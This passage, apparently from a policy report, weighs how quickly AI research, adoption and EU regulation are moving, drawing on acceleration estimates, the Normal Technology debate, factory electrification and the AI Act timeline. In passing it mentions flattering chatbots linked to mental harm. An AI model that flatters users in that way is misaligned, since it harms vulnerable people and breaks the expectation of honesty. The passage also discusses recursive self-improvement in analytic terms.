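A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 per cent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time would take about ten times more effort, or a 500-fold increase. If so much work is duplicated that a tenfold speed-up takes a hundred times the effort, the required increase is 5,000-fold.

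In principle, AI could also improve its own software in the kind of loop Good described. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a loop is about as likely as not to accelerate progress, but their conclusion does not depend on it. Their conservative scenario assumes that there is no loop and that power shortages stop training runs from growing once AI reaches parity.

| After parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
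|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No growth | 2 times a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Compute for running models | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| AI research effort | 5 times a year | 25 times a year |
| Total increase in ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Even the conservative column far exceeds the requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold because experiments and equipment would hold research back, but this still leaves a thousandfold margin.

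### Living through it

To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

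If everything sped up equally, including people, history would run faster but end up in the same place. The danger comes from "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people still think, argue and learn at the old rate, and many institutions follow fixed calendars. A better version of the thought experiment therefore keeps the century at its normal length but lets everyone stay awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

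At the same tenfold pace, a president elected for four years would govern through forty years' worth of new technology, and a law that took 40 months to produce would arrive after 33 years' worth of change. Collingridge's advice to watch for errors and correct them would also become harder to follow, because errors take time to show up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help a good deal, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people can make good decisions.

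### When would AI progress sustain itself?

Economists have since examined the feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee it, despite Good's confidence, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

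Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

(algorithmic efficiency from research effort) × (research effort from AI capability) × (AI capability from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

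The best available figure is lower, at 9 per cent a point, compounded. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

Both numbers could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and if AI had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be 4 per cent a point. But the threshold may be too high. One estimate they list puts annual growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if everything else stayed the same. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for determining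 whether a self-sustaining acceleration will happen.

A loop that is not self-sustaining can still speed up AI progress considerably. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three elasticities is just under 0.6. Each gain in efficiency would then eventually lead to another gain about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The whole series adds up to about 2.4 times the original gain, so AI progress could double in speed.

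Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The loop can run even if only the narrow capabilities improve. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can practise such tasks repeatedly. It is much harder to check whether a hospital is better organised or a research programme is worth ten years' work. Progress in software, mathematics and games may therefore speed up well before progress in other fields.

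Even a narrow acceleration may be brief. If software uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, however intelligent it is. AI might quickly exhaust improvements of this kind and leave the harder ones to people.

### What the latest measurements show

AI companies have begun to publish data on how much their own research is speeding up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

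These are real tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents, so they are more informative than an artificial test. But the method has weaknesses. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in its earlier figures had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

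OpenAI's staff may also have started giving agents different work as the models improved. The Russian technology site iXBT relays this warning from OpenAI in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff learned to pick jobs that agents do well, success rates would rise even with the same model. If they moved on to harder jobs, the figures would understate the improvement. Staff credited people with most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

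Unlike OpenAI's figures, which cover one company, the Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from all the main developers. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the index's highest score had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The best models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

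The index gives a rough measure of how far AI can advance while a law is being made. GPT-4 scored 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. A law based on the AI of that month that took 39 months to come into force would have taken effect in June 2026, alongside Claude Fable 5, which scored 162. If the index rose 14 points a year, it would gain 46 points over the next 39 months, compared with 36 over the previous 39.

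Progress may now be faster than 14 points a year. A Globaia dashboard that uses Epoch's data lists a highest score of 174, reached in November 2026. The 14-point trend would have given about 167 by then. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main result, that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

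METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers the figure very uncertain. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

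The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi, a blogger who considers the trend extremely dangerous, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Regulators who see only public models may therefore notice such a change late.

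### What could hold progress back?

The most obvious objection to the idea that AI could bring a century of change in a decade is that some work requires waiting, which Vinge left out of his forecast. Suppose a project takes ten years, half spent thinking and half spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies. AI researchers could plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories and, later, robots to work in them. Finally, the slowest field does not set the average rate of progress. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine made no progress.

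If that last reply is right, the average could still hold, but the comparison with the twentieth century is weaker. The compressed decade was frightening because it contained jet aircraft, penicillin and the atomic bomb as well as computers. A century of progress in mathematics and software would badly strain some institutions, such as those responsible for computer security, while drug regulators might see much less change. The other replies support the original claim better because they imply faster progress in the physical sciences too.

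Compute is a bottleneck in AI research because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers would achieve much less than ten times as much if they had to share the same chips. OpenAI expects that compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit progress more as agents take over the other tasks.

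There is also evidence that better algorithms help mainly in large training runs. This is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing but algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms stopped improving too, the only remaining growth would come from compute for running models, which increases about 1,000-fold over the decade. That meets the basic requirement of 600-fold growth but not the more cautious one of 10,000-fold, so the conclusion would no longer be safe.

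One reply is that better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, though they expect it to work more slowly than the loop through better algorithms. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

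Ideas also get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this in their model and argue that research effort would grow fast enough to overcome it. For AI software, they say that doubling research effort generally more than doubles efficiency, while Cunningham and colleagues assume that it exactly doubles efficiency. The higher figure would lower the 15 per cent threshold, so the loop might become self-sustaining sooner.

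A different objection is that AI lacks judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and compute. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the failures were specific and would matter in most research.

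Everyday work is also messier than benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with popular forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. He finds that agents at work handle much shorter tasks than those forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. This is a good reason to distrust the steepest forecasts but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since agents' success rate there on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

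### From the laboratory to everything else

None of these measurements shows how fast life is changing outside AI companies. The Epoch index records test scores, OpenAI's figures cover its own research, and METR studied well-specified tasks at one company. Even within OpenAI, more activity does not prove that science is moving faster, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

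The economic evidence so far points to a much smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. How quickly AI is adopted therefore matters as much to most institutions as how quickly it improves.

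MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one way the physical economy could catch up. If AI and skilled robots could do almost all human work, factories could build the robots and equipment for more factories, and the supply of human workers would no longer limit industrial growth. They expect this to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

If change reaches the wider economy quickly, it may do more harm than the same change spread over a longer time. Cunningham and colleagues mention the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hurt many American manufacturing towns, as a case in which some economists think the speed made the damage worse. When an occupation shrinks over thirty years, much of the adjustment happens as older workers retire and younger ones choose something else, but if it shrinks in five, mid-career workers lose their jobs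 and retraining schemes have to deal with all of them at once.

Institutional inertia becomes more harmful for a similar reason. Regulators need time to hire experts, and courts and elections have procedures that nobody can safely rush. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they might use to take control of institutions. A slow legislature can usually correct a mistake later, but it may not be able to if someone uses the delay to change who makes the rules.

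Institutions can also slow the technology itself. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues treat such resistance as a serious obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration, even if the technical conditions for it are met. Narrow restrictions may achieve less. When OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power it used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 per cent within a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

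## Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Most institutions deal with a technology only once people use it. A labour ministry has nothing to respond to until employers put a model to work, however fast it improves in the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base the best-known case for gradual change on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, and they expect it to take decades.

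"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend treating it as a tool that people can control. The paper forecasts a median outcome without assigning probabilities, and it doesn't look beyond a world with much more advanced AI than today's. It points out that early in the industrial revolution, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

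### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or organisation to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process through which use spreads, sometimes with new laws and norms. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a developer trains a better model, a software company builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms eventually take up the tool in large numbers.

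Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process slightly differently, splitting diffusion into early adoption and adaptation:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
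| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

The limit on invention is the least convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and cite a study of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have a harder time in fields that publish more papers. But the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic suggests that herding around established ideas isn't holding AI companies back much now. The argument doesn't need this limit, because the later ones would apply even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

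Innovation is slow where a system has to learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety limited how much driving each round could add. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, needed only a few hours.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables, because more complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators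 such as the US Food and Drug Administration and laws such as the EU's AI Act also enforce caution. The sepsis example is only partly reassuring, however, because hospitals were already using the tool when it failed.

If this is right, institutions can concentrate on how people deploy AI and worry less about how fast it improves. Slow adoption would also ease Collingridge's dilemma, because harms would appear while relatively few people depended on the technology. But institutions may not use the time they have. Industrialisation was also gradual, yet American states took about half a century to introduce workers' compensation.

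### How factories electrified

The main historical parallel is the electrification of American factories. A factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but steam engines still supplied about 80 per cent of the power for driving machines around 1900 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). David (1990) puts the electric share at less than 5 per cent in 1899. That share had passed 50 per cent by 1919 and reached about 78 per cent in 1929.

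In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. At first, manufacturers only replaced the engine with an electric motor. In one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its shafts, belts and layout stayed the same.

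Engineers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor, since the factory no longer needed overhead shafts. The factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines in whatever order suited the work, and one department could stop without stopping the rest.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay in factory electrification to old factories that still worked. Replacing them did not pay until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good. Electricity also remained expensive until large regional power companies expanded and their rates fell in real terms after 1914–17. This expansion required political change as well as better generators, because the companies first had to escape regulation by individual towns.

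Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electricity was only one reason for the faster growth after 1919. Firms had another reason to reorganise because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before.

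Factories electrified slowly enough that even a slow legislature could have passed a law before they changed much. Between 1899 and 1919, the electric share of factory power rose by a little over two percentage points a year, or about 7.5 points in the 40 months a law might take.

The same history shows that the speed of adoption depends partly on institutions. Town regulation helped to keep factories on steam power, and changing that regulation helped them switch to electricity. Narayanan himself advises governments to promote the spread of AI by training workers, digitising records and building energy infrastructure. Any government that succeeds will have chosen faster adoption, and will have less time to adjust to it.

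### What the adoption figures show

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare AI with three earlier technologies, counting the years from what they consider the first usable product.

| Technology | Year zero | Use at work | When home use reached roughly 40–45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896 (power line from Niagara Falls) | 10% of factory power in year 8 | Year 26 |
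| Personal computer | 1977 (first mass-market models) | 25% of workers in year 7, 46% in year 16 | Year 22 |
| Internet | 1995 (commercial opening) | 26% of workers in year 5, 42% in year 6 | Year 5 |
| Generative AI | 2019 (GPT-2) | 33% of workers in year 5, 45% in year 7 | Years 5–6 |

On these figures, generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. But the home figures measure different things: homes with electric service, households with a computer or internet access, and individual adults who use AI. Wiring a house is a much bigger commitment than typing a question into a chatbot, so the comparison with electricity makes AI adoption look faster. The comparison with computers has the opposite bias, because one person with a computer is enough to count the whole household, while the AI figure counts adults individually.

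The starting date matters too, because hardly anyone outside AI research used GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang also date when each technology acquired a mass standard, which was 1981 for computers, with the IBM PC, and November 2022 for AI, with ChatGPT. From those dates, computers took 12 years to reach about 45 per cent of workers, and AI took three and a half.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than their employees have. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms with employees, 3.7 per cent were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10 per cent in October 2025. The following month the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17 per cent. By October 2026 it was 24 per cent. Most of the jump in late 2025 came from the new question, so joining the two series to show more than sixfold growth in three years overstates the growth.

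Even taken separately, the two series show adoption speeding up in percentage points but slowing down in proportional terms. Under the old question, the share rose by about 3 percentage points a year and doubled roughly every 17 months. Under the new one, it has been rising by 7.6 points a year and would take about 22 months to double at that pace. If it continued at 7.6 points a year, the share would rise by 25 points during the preparation of a law that took 40 months, over three times the change in factory electrification. However, using AI for a single business function is a much lower bar than running machinery on electric power.

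The gap between workers and firms exists partly because the Census figure counts a small shop and a large corporation as one business each. Many people also use AI at work without their employer having decided to adopt it. A regulator who asks firms which systems they have bought will miss that use, much as Liu's employment statistics missed the warehouse robots.

The widest gap is between how many people have used AI and how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive during the hours they used AI. People had taken up the technology very quickly, but most work had probably barely changed.

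Narayanan and Kapoor return to the speed of adoption in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried one on any given day. They also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Curious people can try a chatbot in that time, but nobody can reorganise their work around it. A year later, the number of users had apparently only doubled.

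That slowdown did not last. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They say AI has been adopted faster than the personal computer but very unevenly, with over half the population using it in some countries and probably under 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026) describes the pattern so far as normal to the point of being boring. People hear about a tool, watch early adopters, try it and keep it if it helps. This is an account of how people come to adopt a tool, and they could follow these steps at almost any speed.

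The figure an institution should watch depends on its job. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue needs to know about hours and productivity. A medical regulator needs to know which tasks doctors hand over to AI, and a security agency may care only about how many people have access to it.

### The case for abnormal technology

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that they focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, hires IT staff and trains its doctors, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's view of a treatment plan can just type in the question. Because AI is so general and in some ways so like a person, people can fit it into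 their work as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

The group adds that slow adoption by most of the economy might not matter much, because the important users in its scenario are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers, and in one survey 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

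It also objects to measuring AI's importance by how many hours people use it. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, the rates resembled what popular chatbots suggested to people who asked how to set a tariff policy. The government denies using AI for this. If an official had done so, it would have taken one session, which would barely change the results of a survey of work hours.

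The group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data AI needed, and that amount could fall. This is a good argument that the software could learn faster, but a weaker one that permission would come sooner, because a company would still have to show that its cars rarely kill anyone. That takes millions of miles of driving, however quickly the software learned.

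The two sides are far apart on the facts of AI use in medicine. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys measure different behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor add that asking for a second opinion is very different from handing over the decision, and that malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing it over.

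People used to meet a new technology gradually. They tried the internet at work or at a friend's house and bought a computer once prices had fallen, by which time they had some practice. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that this has changed, because new AI capabilities now reach hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this makes adoption feel much faster than it is. But some effects on society need no reorganisation. AI companions became popular and flattering chatbots were linked to mental harm within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that both developments surprised most observers.

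### Where the buffer could fail

AI might remove the obstacles to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the view that very capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Electric motors could do none of this, so the factory precedent might not apply. Sarma and colleagues consider the current evidence on diffusion mixed.

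AI can probably shorten some delays much more than others. It can teach people to use it, connect old databases and write manuals for new procedures, but it is much less able to take legal responsibility for a patient or make a firm scrap equipment that still works. Even if an AI engineer in 1905 could have designed an excellent single-storey factory in an afternoon, the owner of a sound steam-powered mill would still have had good reason not to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

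The AI Futures Project answers that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That would speed up adoption, but it might also remove rules that give institutions time to adapt.

Competition could also erode the buffer. If one firm cuts costs by using AI carelessly, its rivals may have to follow or lose customers. Regulation reduces this pressure because it binds all competitors at once, so a hospital can't gain an advantage from a device that no hospital may use. The buffer should therefore be strongest in closely regulated fields and weakest where no regulator has authority over the competitors, as with rival armies. The AI Futures Project considers these users the most important.

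Competition can bring rapid adoption without much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in law, where both sides of a dispute may use AI to produce more work without making their clients better off. Low productivity growth would not give courts more time to adapt, because they would still have to read all the extra filings.

Slow adoption offers least protection against harms that need only a few users. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If one in a million of the 700 million weekly users wanted to cause serious harm, that would be 700 people, and slow adoption by others would not hinder them.

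Slow adoption can make this problem worse. An attacker needs only one working tool, but defenders have to update the systems of every hospital and water company, many of which adopt new technology slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the blog oliviahelens, warns against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience, which is society's ability to absorb unforeseen shocks and recover from them. This is sensible, but resilience also depends on slow organisations making changes, so governments would need to start well before the economic effects of AI look urgent.

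Slow adoption is therefore likely to give a pensions ministry or a medical regulator much more time than it gives an agency that deals with cyberattacks.

### What would count against each side

We can learn little from new models about who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, since it concerns what happens after capabilities improve. Their position is consistent, but it means that the thesis has to be tested against data on how people use AI.

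Narayanan has apparently named one such test. According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over. OpenAI's agents now finish some research tasks on their own, but they are not yet as reliable as people expect an assistant to be. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades.

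A sharp rise in the hours people spend using AI would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI diffuses slowly, especially if productivity also rose across many industries. So would the rapid replacement of old statistical formulas by modern AI in criminal justice or child protection, where they predict that diffusion will stay slow. In their guide, they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

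The AI Futures Project expects such self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025, so it may be some time before its forecast can be proved wrong. Its claim about adoption is easier to check. If AI companies automate most of their own research and the share of work hours involving AI elsewhere still rises by only a percentage point or two a year, then superhuman ability does not remove the ordinary obstacles to adoption. The project would also be wrong about aggressive adopters if they kept facing lawsuits, recalls and lost customers, and more cautious competitors overtook them.

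## How quickly have governments responded to AI so far?

Extra time helps governments only if they use it. The European Union is the best-documented example of whether they do, because *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls its AI Act the first comprehensive AI law and EU bodies publish the date of each step.

### The AI Act, stage by stage

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the first public hint of the Act to a "cryptic few sentences" in a European Commission paper for a leaders' meeting in May 2019. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal two years later. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a common text. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the law firm Cooley's guide to the latest changes, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces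 New Rules*.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 19 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
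| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement and transparency rules begin | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products apply | 87 |

Friedman's three delays fit this record well. Recognition took about 23 months, from the leaders' meeting to the proposal. Action took 39 months, from the proposal to a law in force. The third delay, between the law and its main effects, will be 40 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets credit. If Parliament and the Council had worked twice as fast, the duties for these systems would still have begun nearly seven years after the leaders' meeting.

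The technology changed a great deal while legislators negotiated. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems mainly by use, with strict duties for a system meant to screen job applicants and few for one meant to filter spam. A model that can do both has no obvious place in this scheme. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed a definition of general-purpose AI. That December, the Council gave general-purpose systems their own title in the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*.

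ChatGPT had come out six days earlier. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* reports that ChatGPT's rapid adoption caught policymakers off guard and led to large changes in the Act. Officials had evidently noticed general-purpose AI before most of the public did, but had not expected so many people to be using it so soon. In 2023 Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, and the final Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI.

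The duties in this late addition began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, more than two years before the high-risk duties that were in the draft from the start. One likely reason is that only a few companies build such models and a single body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises them. Those companies can also rely on a code of practice. High-risk systems come from many companies, which need detailed technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries.

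The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the compliance deadline for stand-alone AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Its preamble explains that neither the standards nor the authorities were ready in time. Systems built into products such as toys and medical devices got another year, to August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with those dates as the latest possible start, but Parliament and the Council fixed the dates. Companies can now plan around them, though legislators will have to decide again whether to postpone the duties if the standards are delayed further.

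The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A company that has a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The extra sixteen months will let more systems qualify for this exemption.

The Omnibus moved quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The original law took 39 months, though the comparison is not quite fair because amending parts of an existing law is easier than writing a new one. Still, the EU's legislators evidently work much faster when they face a deadline.

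### Eleven months or nine years

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (often called "nudification" apps) or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include the ban. It came six weeks before the scandal that prompted the ban.

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a bikini picture of himself made with Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. Users then got Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU's ban on nudifier apps directly to the outrage over the Grok images.

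The Commission opened an investigation 26 days after the scandal began (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It could do so because the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to manage the risk of spreading illegal content. In March, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on the systems themselves (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). They reached a deal with the Council on 7 May, after a little over four months, and the ban applied from 2 December, after eleven months.

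Eleven months is fast for a new EU prohibition, but the technology is much older than the scandal. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the technology's spread to 2017, which makes the lag about nine years. It also reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sued for damages over pornographic deepfakes in 2024.

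Ogburn had the same trouble deciding when a lag begins. The longer figure better measures institutional lag here, because the harm existed throughout those years and many of the victims were easy to identify. It overstates the lag somewhat, since a 2024 directive already required member states to criminalize sharing such images. The shorter figure measures how fast the EU can act once a harm dominates the news.

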